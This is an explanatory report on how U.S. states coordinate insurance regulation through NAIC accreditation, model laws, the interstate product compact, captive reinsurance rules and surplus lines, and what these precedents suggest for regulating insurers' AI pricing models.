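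In the most recent case, a committee of the NAIC, a private association, voted in March 2025 to suspend Puerto Rico's accreditation because of gaps in its laws, and an appeals panel upheld the decision, according to ResourcePro's *Puerto Rico Takes Key Step Toward Restoring NAIC Accreditation*. Puerto Rico had licensed some insurers under a special regime for international business. The legislature passed a law, in effect from November 24, 2025, that applied rules on capital, investments, reinsurance and corporate governance to those that also operate in U.S. states, according to ResourcePro's *New Rules Align Puerto Rico's CIS Multistate Insurers with NAIC Standards*. The NAIC restored Puerto Rico's accreditation in January 2026, ten months after the committee's vote, according to the Puerto Rico Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Circular Letter No. CC-2026-2057-D* (2026).

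### Whether accreditation prevented failures

The GAO counted 276 insurer insolvencies from 1986 to 1992 and 109 from 1993 to 2000, a fall from about 39 a year to about 14. It thought several factors had probably contributed. The comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to accreditation, partly because fewer than half the states were accredited when the second period began. The accreditation program did change insurance departments, which employed 165 financial analysts in 1990 and 471 in 2000.

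States could pass the laws and still supervise insurers poorly. In seven of the ten states accredited in 1992, Fogel found that examiners generally did not follow the NAIC's handbook in areas crucial to detecting insolvency. Some relied on unverified figures from insurers.

The weakness became obvious in 1999, when regulators uncovered a $200 million fraud. The financier Martin Frankel was accused of secretly buying small insurers and looting them over eight years, and seven companies failed. Tennessee and Mississippi were the principal regulators of several of them, and the NAIC had accredited both states in 1994, while the thefts were under way. The accreditation standards did not cover how a state vets an insurer's new owners, although such vetting might have stopped the scheme at the start. After the fraud, the GAO recommended adding standards for this vetting, and the current program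 includes them.

The program is also limited to solvency, and anyone who proposes a new standard has to explain how it relates directly to monitoring it. A rule against unfair discrimination by pricing models would be hard to justify on that basis, because an insurer can discriminate and still be solvent. A new required law also needs several rounds of 60 percent votes and takes at least four years to go into effect. In 2009 the NAIC was considering a separate accreditation program for market conduct, but it had not finished the plan.

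### Agent licensing and the 1999 deadline

An agent who wanted to sell insurance in twenty states once had to satisfy twenty sets of licensing rules. In the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, Congress gave the states three years to fix this. At least 29 jurisdictions, a bare majority of the 56 in the NAIC, had to adopt uniform or reciprocal licensing laws. Otherwise the Act would preempt certain state licensing laws and could lead to a national licensing body, the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB).

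The NAIC and the states chose reciprocity, a form of mutual recognition that let states keep their different requirements, and left uniformity as a longer-term goal. In 2000 the NAIC produced the Producer Licensing Model Act, which most states passed. The act requires a state to license an agent from another reciprocal state who sends an application, a fee and proof of a home-state license in good standing. The state must also accept the home state's continuing education rules.

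The states met the target, and no national body took over. The assessment was not entirely independent, however. Congress had made the NAIC responsible for certifying, in consultation with state regulators, which states passed, as the GAO noted in 2002. By March 2009 the NAIC had certified 47 states and other jurisdictions.

New York, California and Florida, three of the four most populous states, were not among the states with full reciprocity because they generally did not accept other states' licensing standards. Some states had a good reason to hold out. Only 17 were checking applicants' fingerprints against national criminal records, and some of those did not want to admit unchecked agents from other states, as full reciprocity would have required. California's checks had found applicants who failed to disclose felony convictions for forgery, grand theft and filing false claims.

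States without fingerprint checks usually told the GAO that they lacked the legal authority to conduct them. Some state and industry officials blamed opposition from industry groups and thought further progress was unlikely unless Congress granted the authority. The GAO therefore urged Congress to look for ways to give every state access to national checks. This federal help would have addressed one specific problem without requiring a federal regulator.

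Uniformity lagged further behind, and the deadline had produced little beyond what Congress specified. Some states required separate licenses for products that the model act put under one license, and some had their own category for luggage insurance. The NAIC had adopted more detailed uniform standards in 2002 but did not check in its certification process whether states followed them.

Congress considered reviving the national body, NARAB, in 2008 and passed a law in 2015 that created it whether or not states met a deadline. Agents licensed in their home states could join NARAB and get authority to sell in other states, while state regulators kept their power to discipline agents. But the president had to nominate NARAB's board and the Senate had to confirm it, and the seats stayed empty for years. The 1999 threat, which Congress never had to carry out, led states to change more laws than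 the 2015 law did in those years.

### Data security without a penalty

After several large thefts of customers' records from health insurers, the NAIC adopted the Insurance Data Security Model Law in 2017. It requires insurers and agents to have a written security program based on their risks, to investigate breaches and to notify the regulator. That October, the Treasury urged states to enact it promptly. It also recommended that Congress set the requirements, and leave enforcement to state regulators, if the states had not produced uniform rules within five years.

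Five years later the states did not have uniform rules, and Congress had not acted. By early 2026 at least 28 jurisdictions had enacted some version of the model, according to CompassMSP (2026), a technology vendor that advises insurance agencies. That is half of the NAIC's members after more than eight years. Uniformity is probably lower than this count suggests, since the NAIC's map, *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026), states that it does not show whether a state's law contains every element of the model.

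The count is a weaker measure of how well states protect data. New York, for instance, has applied its own cybersecurity regulation to insurers since 2017. But an insurer that sells nationally has to work out which version of the rules applies in each state, and the Treasury wanted to solve that problem.

The Treasury's warning was much weaker than the earlier threat over agent licensing. The 1999 Act had already specified what would happen if states missed the deadline, so they could avoid federal preemption only by changing their laws. In 2017 preemption would have required a new statute, and state legislators could reasonably guess that Congress would not pass one. The data security law is also not one of the 22 that accreditation requires, so a state's insurers face no duplicate examinations if its legislature doesn't adopt it. Data security may also have been a harder subject, because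 the model law imposes costs on companies, while the licensing act saved many of them money.

An NAIC model law on AI would start from a similar position. Unlike the AI bulletin, it would have to pass each state's legislature.

### Whether a private association writes state law

The more effective the NAIC's pressure is, the more it matters who controls it. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the main objection in *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* (2018). Many state insurance codes require insurers to follow the latest version of NAIC manuals on accounting, reserves and other matters. When the NAIC revises a manual, it therefore changes the law in those states without a vote of any legislature.

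He argues that this violates the separation of powers and the limits on delegating legislative power in every state constitution, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?*, and he urges states to remove the references. He also told a conference that accreditation can coerce states into passing laws and that the NAIC acts like a government body without the accountability of one, ThinkAdvisor reported in 2018. The NAIC is not subject to administrative law, which gives the public rights to notice, comment and court review when an agency makes rules.

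In its pamphlet, the NAIC defends the program as resting on "the interdependence of independent state regulators", who each answer to their own constituents. States chose to take part, and their legislatures passed the required laws. Before a new law becomes an accreditation standard, the NAIC consults legislators, governors, companies and consumer groups and holds public hearings. A state can satisfy a standard through a law, a regulation or an administrative practice.

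That answers the objection fairly well for model laws, because each legislature votes on them and has years to object. It answers it much less well for the manuals, because changes to a manual that the standards incorporate need no waiting period. The minutes of the accreditation committee's March 23, 2026, meeting show that it adopted a year of revisions to six NAIC publications "by immediate reference" in one unanimous vote. The groups responsible for the publications had labeled all of the revisions "insignificant" for accreditation purposes. One of these revisions was a new guideline requiring life insurers to use a cash flow test to show that their reserves are adequate under certain reinsurance deals. The guideline may be sound regulation, but a life insurer would probably consider it significant.

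A legislature would also find Schwarcz's advice hard to follow. One of the 22 standards calls for insurers to use the NAIC's accounting manual together with all later revisions that the accreditation committee adopts. Legislators remain free to freeze their state's law at an older edition, but doing so could eventually put the state's accreditation at risk.

The NAIC's point about constituents is also limited, because Ohio's voters can hold Ohio's regulator to account but have no say over the officials from Kentucky or South Dakota who sit on the committee. Opponents of state AI laws make much the same complaint when one large state's rules affect people in other states. A federal agency would at least have to follow administrative law, though it would also take the final decision away from the states.

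State legislatures can keep some oversight without giving up common standards. Indiana law requires the state's insurance department to submit a report before it applies an NAIC document that the state's code incorporates by reference. The department submitted one for the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2022). The report gives lawmakers a chance to notice a change before it takes effect, although it does not require them to vote on it.

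## The interstate compact for approving insurance products

A life insurer that wanted to sell a new policy nationally once had to send the text to every state's insurance department. Each department checked it against that state's statutes and could demand different wording, so an insurer could end up with dozens of versions of one contract. Life insurers complained that this made them slower to market than banks and securities firms, which sold competing savings products under federal regulation. After the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, Congress considered letting life insurers choose a federal charter, according to the Insurance Compact's *Position Statement 1-2022* (2022).

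State regulators already ran a joint review service called CARFRA, but it attracted fewer insurers than they wanted. In 2003 an NAIC officer told Congress that differences between state laws were the main obstacle. The states needed common rules with the force of law, so they chose an interstate compact, a contract between states that each state's legislature enacts.

### How a single filing works

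Colorado and Utah enacted the compact first, in 2004. By mid-June 2006, 27 states with 41 percent of national premium had joined, Insurance Journal (2006) reported, and the compact's joint agency held its first meeting. The agency is the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission, which also goes by the name Insurance Compact. Its procedure has four steps:

1. **Writing a standard.** State regulators draft a uniform standard for one type of product and take comments for several months. The commission needs a two-thirds vote to adopt it, and each state has one vote.
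2. **Opting out.** A state has 10 business days after adoption to request a stay while it pursues an opt-out. According to the Insurance Compact's *Briefing Sheet on Implied Congressional Consent*, a legislature can also opt out of a standard, or leave the compact, at any time.
3. **Filing.** An insurer sends its product to the commission once, and the commission's staff check it against the standard.
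4. **Approval.** The insurer can then sell the product in the participating states. The uniform standard takes the place of each state's own rules on what the product must contain.

Insurers can still file with individual states, and a product filed that way has to follow state law. They pay the usual state filing fees either way, so a state loses no fee income by joining the compact.

Unlike a model law, the compact requires a legislature to vote only once, after which regulators can write and revise standards that apply in that state. This makes the compact much faster but also led to the main legal challenge against it.

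### Membership and results

At the end of 2025 the compact had 48 members: 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. California, Florida, New York and South Carolina were not members. The first three had also resisted full reciprocity in agent licensing. The compact covers life insurance, annuities, disability income insurance and long-term care insurance, which pays for help with daily living. Not every member takes part in all four. North Dakota joined in 2023 without long-term care, and the commission has let it delay the disability income standards until May 2027 while the state decides whether to opt out.

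According to the Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report*, the commission approved 15,770 products between June 2007 and December 2025. It estimates that insurers would otherwise have made about 559,600 separate state filings, or roughly 35 for each product. The 291 companies registered in 2025 made 1,120 main filings that year and collected 85 percent of national premium in the lines the compact covers. The reported total of product filings rose from 1,601 in 2024 to 3,332 in 2025, mostly because the commission changed how it counts them.

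Approval took 29 days on average as of March 2026, according to the Insurance Compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026). A faster track for experienced filers took 11.5 business days. Reviews were slower in 2025, when the commission had a vacant actuary position and received unusually complex annuity filings. Staff closed the fast track for parts of that year.

These figures are good evidence that the compact saves insurers time and paperwork, but they do not measure whether customers got better or worse policies. The commission depends on fees from insurers that can file elsewhere, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied, although state regulators vote on the standards.

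### *Amica v. Wertz*

In January 2014 Martin Fisher bought a $500,000 life insurance policy from Amica and named Michael Wertz as the beneficiary. The policy's suicide exclusion let Amica refuse the death benefit if Fisher died by suicide within two years of the policy's start, the longest period the commission's standard allowed. A Colorado statute allowed only one year. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, a little over thirteen months after the policy began, and Amica refused to pay.

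If Amica had filed the policy with Colorado's regulator, the one-year limit would have applied. The NAIC (2018) pointed this out in support of Amica, arguing that the statute still applied to every policy that insurers did not submit to the commission. But on that view, an insurer could reduce a Colorado family's protection by choosing where to file.

A federal trial judge ruled for Amica. On appeal, the Tenth Circuit asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the legislature could delegate this power to an interstate commission. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado court held that it could not. Colorado's constitution gives the power to make law to the legislature, which may let an agency fill in the details of a statute but not contradict it. Since the legislature could not have let a state agency override the one-year limit, it could not let an interstate agency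 do so either.

Amica argued that the legislature had kept control because it could opt out of any standard. The court replied that a chance to reject a rule afterwards does not cure an improper delegation. An opt-out applied only to the future, and a standard could take effect while the legislature was out of session. It also did not matter that Colorado's insurance commissioner might have voted for the standard, because only the legislature can override its own statute. Schwarcz's objection to the NAIC's manuals rests on the same principle.

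The court acknowledged that a compact's rules can override state law if Congress has approved the compact, but it found that Congress had not approved this one. It limited its ruling to compacts without that approval and to conflicts with Colorado statutes. Wertz and Amica settled before the Tenth Circuit decided the appeal.

### Whether Congress consented

The Constitution requires Congress's consent for compacts between states, but since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893) the U.S. Supreme Court has required it only for compacts that encroach on federal power. According to the Insurance Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement*, the drafters of the insurance compact thought it did not encroach on federal power because the McCarran-Ferguson Act had left insurance to the states.

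Congressional consent also strengthens a compact that does not legally require it. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), the Supreme Court held that when Congress authorizes an agreement between states on a subject suitable for federal legislation, the agreement becomes federal law. Standards written by state regulators could then preempt a state statute. This would create something close to a national rule without a national regulator, at least in the participating states.

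In 2022 the commission adopted its position statement, arguing that Congress had already implicitly consented to the compact. An October 2006 law authorized the District of Columbia to join an insurance product compact and delegate power to its commission. The statement relies on cases in which the Supreme Court inferred consent from Congress's actions. In *Virginia v. Tennessee*, for example, Congress had drawn judicial and electoral districts using the boundary the two states had agreed on. The life insurers' trade group and the commission's consumer advisers supported the statement.

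The argument is plausible, but a court does not have to accept it. The 2006 law addressed only the District. In *Cuyler*, the Supreme Court mentioned a similar law for the District, but only as reaffirming the consent Congress had given in 1934 to state compacts on crime. The insurance compact also has a clause that makes any provision ineffective in a state if it exceeds the constitutional power of that state's legislature. The commission argues that reading this clause broadly would defeat the compact's purpose. A court could answer that any consent Congress gave to the compact included this clause.

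### Exceptions for Colorado

The commission also addressed the conflict directly in 2022, when it kept the two-year maximum for suicide exclusions but added an exception for states whose laws require a shorter period. Two member states had shorter limits at the time, according to the Insurance Compact's *Briefing Sheet on Draft Amendments to Address Colorado Statutory Conflict* (2022). North Dakota joined the next year with a one-year limit, and Minnesota adopted one effective January 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What You Need to Know* (2023). Insurers can handle the difference with a clause in one policy form or with separate versions of the form.

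In December 2025 Colorado's insurance commissioner asked for another exception (Conway, 2025). The compact lets insurers charge men and women different prices for long-term care insurance, but Colorado law does not. The American Council of Life Insurers opposed the change in *Colorado's Request to Amend LTCI Rate Filing Standards* (2026), warning of "gradual erosion" of the compact. The trade group suggested that Colorado opt out of the long-term care standards or change its law instead. Colorado answered that opting out could force insurers to refile many of their products.

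The members approved the exception in August 2026 by the required two-thirds vote, according to the Insurance Compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026). It covers only stand-alone long-term care policies, and only in states that have both a statute against pricing by gender and a binding court ruling to support it. Colorado was the only participating state that met the test. A state with the same statute but no such ruling would not qualify, which is an odd way to decide which states' policy choices count, though it limits the number of exceptions.

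### Why auto, home and medical insurance stayed outside

The commission's position statement gives three reasons why uniform rules suited the compact's products. People keep the products for years and take them when they move to another state. The risks of death and illness are not specific to a state. The products also compete with those of federally regulated banks and securities firms.

Auto, home and major medical insurance fit these reasons poorly. A driver who moves to another state usually needs a new policy, because states set their own minimum coverage and their own rules on who pays after a crash. A house doesn't move, and its risks depend on local storms and fires. Medical coverage depends on local hospitals and doctors, the benefits a state requires and the Affordable Care Act. None of these products competes much with bank products.

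Prices are another obstacle. California took an average of 321 days to approve a home insurance rate in 2024, according to the industry-funded Insurance Research Council's *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market*. California's voters elect their insurance commissioner, who would find it hard to leave such decisions to officials from other states.

A dispute over prices caused the first withdrawal from the compact. Long-term care insurers had underestimated their costs and were raising premiums on existing policyholders. In December 2021 the commission voted to keep a rule that let it review and approve increases below 15 percent. South Carolina's legislature decided that the state's own regulator should review all increases, and the state left in May 2022 (Hilton 2022, *ACLI 'disappointed' by South Carolina decision to leave compact*).

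The disputes over suicide exclusions and pricing by gender were about values more than facts. Women on average live longer and use more long-term care, so charging them more can pass the traditional test for unfair discrimination. Colorado still forbids it, and better data would not settle the disagreement. Regulators writing a uniform standard have to choose one side or make an exception.

Values may not be the main reason that other lines of insurance stayed outside the compact, however, since competition from banks and the prospect of a federal charter had pushed life insurance toward it. The compact has also survived disagreements among its members, who have adopted more than 116 uniform standards and twice accommodated Colorado while keeping the rest. States that disagree about fairness can still share rules on other matters, as long as those matters can be separated from fairness.

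### Which parts of AI review resemble a policy form

A policy form is a fixed text that a reviewer can check against a list before anyone buys the product. A reviewer could check some of what regulators want to know about an insurer's AI in the same way. The company's written rules for approving and monitoring models, its vendor contracts, its customer notices and its records of training data could be much the same in every state, so one competent reviewer could check them for many states at once.

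The auto insurer's pricing model is harder to approve this way. A policy's wording stays the same after approval, but the insurer may retrain the model next month. The model's effects also depend on who applies. It might charge two racial groups similar prices in Ohio but very different prices in Virginia, because the drivers, roads and data differ. Regulators would need results from each state and would have to check them again after the model changes. The commission has some experience with continuing review because it collects annual certifications of long-term care rates, but those involve far fewer variables than a modern pricing model.

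States would also have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap between them is acceptable, which is the same kind of question as whether women should pay more for long-term care. States could agree on how to measure the gap and still set different limits. If a common standard allowed what a state's statute prohibits, the state's courts could follow *Amica* unless Congress had clearly consented.

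States can share expertise without delegating any power. In 2025 the commission was developing a pilot, the Center of Expertise, in which regulators from several states comment on a new type of product before the insurer formally files it. Three frequent filers took part. The insurer can still file state by state afterwards, so each state can make its own decision. The same approach could let better-staffed insurance departments help a small one question a complicated model. This would take more specialists than the commission has now, as it was again advertising for an actuary to review filings in August 2026.

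## Regulatory arbitrage between states: captive reinsurance and shifted prices

Amica's choice of where to file a policy put one death benefit in dispute. On a much larger scale, life insurers have used differences between jurisdictions to reduce the money they must hold against their policies. Regulators use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for moving a company, a contract or a risk to a place with weaker rules while keeping much the same business.

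### How a captive lowers required capital

A life insurer must record a reserve, the amount it sets aside for future claims. Its capital is the assets it has beyond its reserves and other debts. State regulators require cautious reserves under statutory accounting. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which most companies use for public reports, produce lower reserves that are closer to the claims an insurer expects.

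Insurers can pay a reinsurer to take over some of their liabilities, and if the deal meets certain conditions, they can remove those liabilities from their own balance sheets. A captive reinsurer belongs to the same corporate group as the insurer that pays it. Koijen and Yogo (2016), in *Shadow Insurance*, show how this works with a small example:

| Stage | Insurer's assets | Insurer's reserve | Insurer's capital | Captive's assets | Captive's reserve | Captive's capital |
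|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurer sells policies for $100 | $110 | $110 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Captive takes over the policies for $100 | $10 | $0 | $10 | $100 | $90 | $10 |

The insurer sells term life insurance, which covers people for a fixed number of years. Statutory rules require the insurer to hold a reserve of $110, which uses up all its capital. The insurer then pays the captive $100 to take over the policies. The captive follows GAAP, so it records a reserve of only $90. It puts $90 in bonds into a trust and gets a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if needed, for the other $20 that the insurer's regulator requires. The insurer has its $10 of capital back and can sell more policies. The captive has $10 left in cash, which it can pay to the parent company as a dividend.

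The policyholders are just as likely to die as before, and no reinsurer outside the group has agreed to pay their claims. If a regulator combined the two balance sheets under the stricter rule, it would find $110 in assets, $110 in reserves and no capital, as before the deal. If the captive had already paid its dividend, the combined company would be $10 short. The bank would cover up to $20 if claims were higher than expected, but in some deals it could then demand the money back from the parent.

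### Why states competed for captives

*The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance* (Harrington, 2015) reports that in the 1990s some insurers kept their reserves low by selling policies with a low, level premium that they had the right to raise later. The NAIC responded in 2000 with a model regulation, Regulation XXX, which sharply increased reserves for term policies, and every state implemented it. A similar rule followed in 2003 for universal life insurance (a type of permanent coverage) with a guarantee that the policy will stay in force.

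South Carolina passed a law in 2002 that let life insurers set up captives there, and other states followed. Vermont required a captive to have only $250,000 in capital and let it count letters of credit as assets. The states wanted jobs and tax revenue, and they took on little of the risk. As Koijen and Yogo explain, when a captive fails, its liabilities return to the insurer that sold the policies. If that insurer fails too, the guaranty associations in all the states where it sold the policies pay the policyholders.

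A stricter state where the insurer's customers live can do little about this arbitrage. The federal Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act of 2010 bars other states from denying an insurer credit for a reinsurance deal if its state of domicile is accredited and has granted that credit.

### Cheaper policies and a larger expected loss

Koijen and Yogo collected the reinsurance agreements that U.S. life insurers reported to regulators for 2002 to 2012. They counted a reinsurer as a "shadow reinsurer" if it belonged to the insurer's own group, had no rating from the agency A.M. Best and was not subject to the reporting and capital rules of the insurer's home state. Liabilities passed to shadow reinsurers grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. Insurers that used them passed on 25 cents of every dollar they insured in 2012, up from 2 cents in 2002. Only 78 companies used shadow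 reinsurers, but they had nearly half the market.

By 2012, MetLife's main insurer, based in New York, had passed on $39.1 billion in liabilities, nearly three times its own capital. An affiliate in Barbados had taken on $28.4 billion from the group. The group as a whole had passed only $5.7 billion to outside reinsurers.

To estimate the effect on prices, Koijen and Yogo used quotes for ten-year term policies and modeled how customers choose between insurers. They assumed that captives lower an insurer's costs but do not directly affect demand for its policies. They estimated that without captives, the average company using them would have charged about 10 percent more in 2012, and the industry would have issued about 7 percent less life insurance.

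The risk estimate relies on stronger assumptions because most captives' financial statements are secret. Koijen and Yogo assumed that captives had no capital under statutory accounting and that the liabilities they took on were as risky as those the insurers kept. Under these assumptions, they estimated that the average company using captives was 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years as the published figures implied. They put the industry's expected loss at $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what the state guaranty funds could pay.

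Some evidence supported the first assumption. Iowa published the statements of eight captives, and under statutory accounting six had significantly negative capital. Together they were $2.7 billion short in 2014. But eight captives in one state may not be typical, and Koijen and Yogo wrote that they could not tell conclusively whether captives increased losses or merely offset inefficient rules. Subtracting one estimate from the other would not settle this, because the price estimate assumes that ratings already reflected the captives' risk and the loss estimate assumes that they did not.

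### Whether the original reserves were too high

Insurers complained that the required reserves were often two to three times what they expected to pay, according to a 2025 NAIC brief. Harrington, whose study the life insurers' trade group funded, makes a similar argument in defense of captives. He says regulators used cautious tables of death rates and seldom updated them as people lived longer. Holding the full reserve in ordinary assets would have made policies more expensive, he argues, and captives let insurers comply at a lower cost. He adds that the insurer's regulator and the captive's regulator generally both had to approve a deal, that rating agencies and lenders examined it, and that most insurers using captives had high ratings.

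Koijen and Yogo also found slightly better average ratings among the insurers that used captives, but those insurers had less capital relative to their risk. Koijen and Yogo disagree with Harrington about how much the rating agencies knew. Harrington relies on the agencies as a check, while Koijen and Yogo write that captives' financial statements were confidential even from the agencies and from regulators in other states.

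The defense is persuasive for term insurance, where the reserve rule probably was too strict. It does not explain why insurers also passed annuities to affiliates, since Regulation XXX does not apply to annuities. That business more than doubled between 2007 and 2012. Koijen and Yogo suggest that insurers were trying to smooth their reserves during the financial crisis.

If the reserve rule was too strict, captives are also evidence against uniformity, since every state had adopted the same mistake and South Carolina offered a way around it. But South Carolina's approach was a poor experiment, because most of the captives' accounts were secret and other states could not learn whether lower reserves were safe. The NAIC later dealt with the problem openly by moving toward reserves based on each insurer's own circumstances.

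### The NAIC's response, from captives to offshore reinsurance

In 2013 New York's financial regulator, led by Benjamin Lawsky, called for a national moratorium on new captive deals. An NAIC study group recommended more disclosure instead. The next year Lawsky wrote to the U.S. Treasury that the practice involved "the gaming of varying insurance laws and regulations" across states, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Adopts New Rules for Insurance Captive Companies*.

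In December 2014 the NAIC adopted Actuarial Guideline 48, which left the full reserve in place but regulated what could back it. High-quality assets have to cover the reserve that an insurer realistically needs, plus a margin, and weaker assets can cover the rest. If that amount were $95 in the example above, the captive could no longer hold only $90 in bonds, but it could still use a letter of credit for the last $15. An insurer that fell short risked a qualified opinion from its actuary, which would attract regulators' attention. The model regulation that followed in 2016 has a stronger penalty, because an insurer that does not fix a shortfall in time gets credit only for the high-quality assets it has.

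By August 2025, 42 jurisdictions had implemented the model regulation and nine more were relying on the guideline. The NAIC had intended to make the regulation an accreditation standard, which probably helped it spread. But the response covered only new deals and only the two types of policies whose reserves had gone up. Its designers also did not want to encourage insurers to move their deals offshore, according to the NAIC's *Project History* (2016).

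Insurers are still moving reserves offshore. In 2026, CNO Financial moved a third block of reserves to its own Bermuda captive (Rosanes, *CNO moves Colonial Penn reserves to Bermuda in third captive deal*, 2026). In August 2025 the NAIC adopted AG 55, a guideline on testing life insurers' reserves under certain reinsurance deals. Early reviews found that deals with reinsurers outside the insurer's home-state rules tended to reduce the required assets by more than other deals did (Debevoise, *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting*, 2026). If such a reinsurer failed, the insurer might have to take the policies back without enough money to support them.

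The NAIC therefore directed a working group to develop, by the end of 2027, an extra capital requirement for life reinsurance outside "reciprocal jurisdictions", places whose supervision U.S. regulators have agreed to recognize. The requirement would apply to business in the Cayman Islands, and reinsurers there asked the NAIC to reconsider (Kent, 2026, *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed capital rules*). Bermuda is a reciprocal jurisdiction, so the requirement would not apply to deals like CNO's and could give insurers a reason to move business there from Cayman.

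Regulators also worry about insurers using the money to buy private credit. These are loans and similar debt that companies arrange privately instead of selling on public markets, which makes them hard to value. In an August 2026 report, the NAIC called private credit a significant risk but said that regulators had trouble identifying all of it. Published totals differ widely. *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, put private credit at about 6 percent of life insurers' general-account assets in 2025. That is less than $600 billion, because general-account assets are only part of the industry's $9.9 trillion total, which also includes separate accounts that hold investments for products such as variable annuities. Rodriguez's trade-press article *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency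 rules* (2026) gave a figure at least twice as large in its headline.

In September 2026 two insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the chief executive of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners, were under federal investigation. The insurers had disclosed that they should have labeled more than $20 billion of loans as involving affiliates. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the NAIC how it was policing Wall Street's influence on insurers. In its reply, the NAIC listed a stricter definition of bonds, the power to challenge private credit ratings and more detailed reporting. It said these new tools did not reflect "an insurance regulatory vacuum requiring enhanced federal guardrails", according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

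The list shows that the NAIC has been active, but not how loans of that size went unlabeled. The NAIC referred questions about the two insurers to Delaware's insurance department. Marc Rowan, the head of the investment firm Apollo, blamed Delaware for missing the problem and warned that states may be tempted to attract insurers by loosening solvency rules. Apollo has a large life insurance business, so Rowan was also criticizing competitors.

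### Price increases that cross state lines

While captives let a lenient state put other states' policyholders at risk, strict regulation in one state can raise homeowners insurance prices in others. *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) combines insurers' rate filings with prices by ZIP code. After losses, insurers raised rates less often and by smaller amounts in tightly regulated states, and made up for it by raising rates in states with lighter regulation.

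Suppose a home insurer loses $60 million more than it expected in a state that lets it raise premiums by only $20 million. It may try to recover some of the remaining $40 million from homeowners in other states. Regulators in those states could object that the new price is excessive, but those who review rates lightly may not notice that the increase came from losses in another state.

A simple comparison of strict and lenient states could mislead, because strict states may also have more hurricanes or more expensive houses. The published version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* addresses this in two ways. It compares prices near state borders, where the risks should be similar but the regulators differ. It also uses states' regulatory rules as an instrumental variable, on the assumption that the rules affect prices only through how strictly a state regulates. Both methods suggest that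 insurers compensate for strict regulation by adjusting prices in less regulated states, and that over time prices move away from the risks they should reflect.

Competition should limit insurers' ability to recover losses in a strict state by raising prices elsewhere, since a local insurer without those losses could charge less. But if several large national insurers suffer losses in the same disaster, they may all try to raise prices in other states. This is not arbitrage in the usual sense, because the insurers obey every state's rules and no company or policy moves. Still, a study of the strict state alone would miss any price increases elsewhere and so overstate the benefits of the state's rule.

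### Surplus-lines insurance

States normally require an insurer to have a license before it sells to their residents. Surplus-lines insurance is an exception for risks that licensed insurers will not take, such as a fireworks factory or a house in a wildfire zone. A specially licensed broker places the policy with an insurer that has no license in the customer's state, usually after documenting that licensed insurers refused. That insurer generally does not need the state's approval for its prices or policy wording. If it fails, the state's guaranty fund usually does not cover the customer's claims.

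The exemption makes sense for a fireworks factory, which has too few comparable businesses for a standard price and can hire an expert to read the contract. Homeowners are less able to judge an unusual policy. A strict price rule can also push them into the surplus-lines market. If licensed insurers cannot charge enough for a house, they decline it, and their refusals allow the broker to go to a surplus-lines insurer. A corporate group that owns both kinds of insurer could decline a homeowner through its licensed company, then accept them through its surplus-lines company.

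The Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act treats surplus lines very differently from reinsurance. Only the customer's home state may regulate the sale of a surplus-lines policy, so that state could impose more requirements, but states have mostly chosen not to regulate prices or wording.

### Which AI rules companies could escape

Reserve rules were easy to avoid because they depended on where the company holding the liabilities was legally based, and an insurance group could choose that location without losing customers. An AI rule that applies to companies based in a state would have the same weakness. A rule that applies to every decision about the state's residents is much harder to avoid, because the company would have to give up those residents' business. Applying both kinds of rule to an insurer, a model vendor and a surplus-lines seller shows the difference most clearly.

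Suppose Ohio required every insurer with its legal home there to test its pricing models for bias. The auto insurer described earlier could ask regulators to approve moving its legal home to another state and keep selling to the same drivers in all twenty states. Some insurance rules already apply based on an insurer's legal home. New Mexico's version of the captive regulation covers life insurers "domiciled in this state", according to the New Mexico Office of Superintendent of Insurance's *Term and Universal Life Insurance Reserve Financing* (2023).

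If Virginia instead required the test for every policy sold to a Virginia driver, an insurer could not avoid it by moving to another state or by using a captive, because reinsurance changes who bears the risk of a crash but not how the insurer set the driver's price. The insurer could still spread the cost of testing across its customers in other states. It would probably have less to shift than a home insurer in a state that holds down total premiums, since banning one variable mostly changes which Virginia drivers pay more.

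Many insurers buy models from outside companies. A vendor in Texas that sells a claims-scoring model to fifty insurers may have no insurance license and sell nothing to the public. If Texas regulated how companies there train models, the vendor could train its model elsewhere and sell the same product. Virginia's insurance regulator may have no direct authority over the vendor, but it can hold each insurer responsible for any model the insurer uses on Virginia residents. The vendor then has to meet Virginia's requirements or lose those sales.

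This works only if someone can inspect the model. A vendor may refuse to reveal its training data or methods, and a small insurer has little power to insist. Regulators had a similar problem with captives, whose accounts officials in other states could not inspect. Virginia could bar insurers from using models that its examiners cannot test, though this might also keep some useful models out of the state.

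A Virginia rule that applied based on the customer's location could still miss a surplus-lines policy (one sold by an insurer not licensed in the state) on a Virginia house if the rule covered only licensed insurers or relied on reviewing filed prices. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI has this gap because it is addressed to insurers licensed in the state. The gap matters less for car insurance, since states generally require drivers to buy compulsory coverage from a licensed insurer. It matters more for houses in areas prone to fires and hurricanes, where an insurer might use a model to score a roof from aerial photographs.

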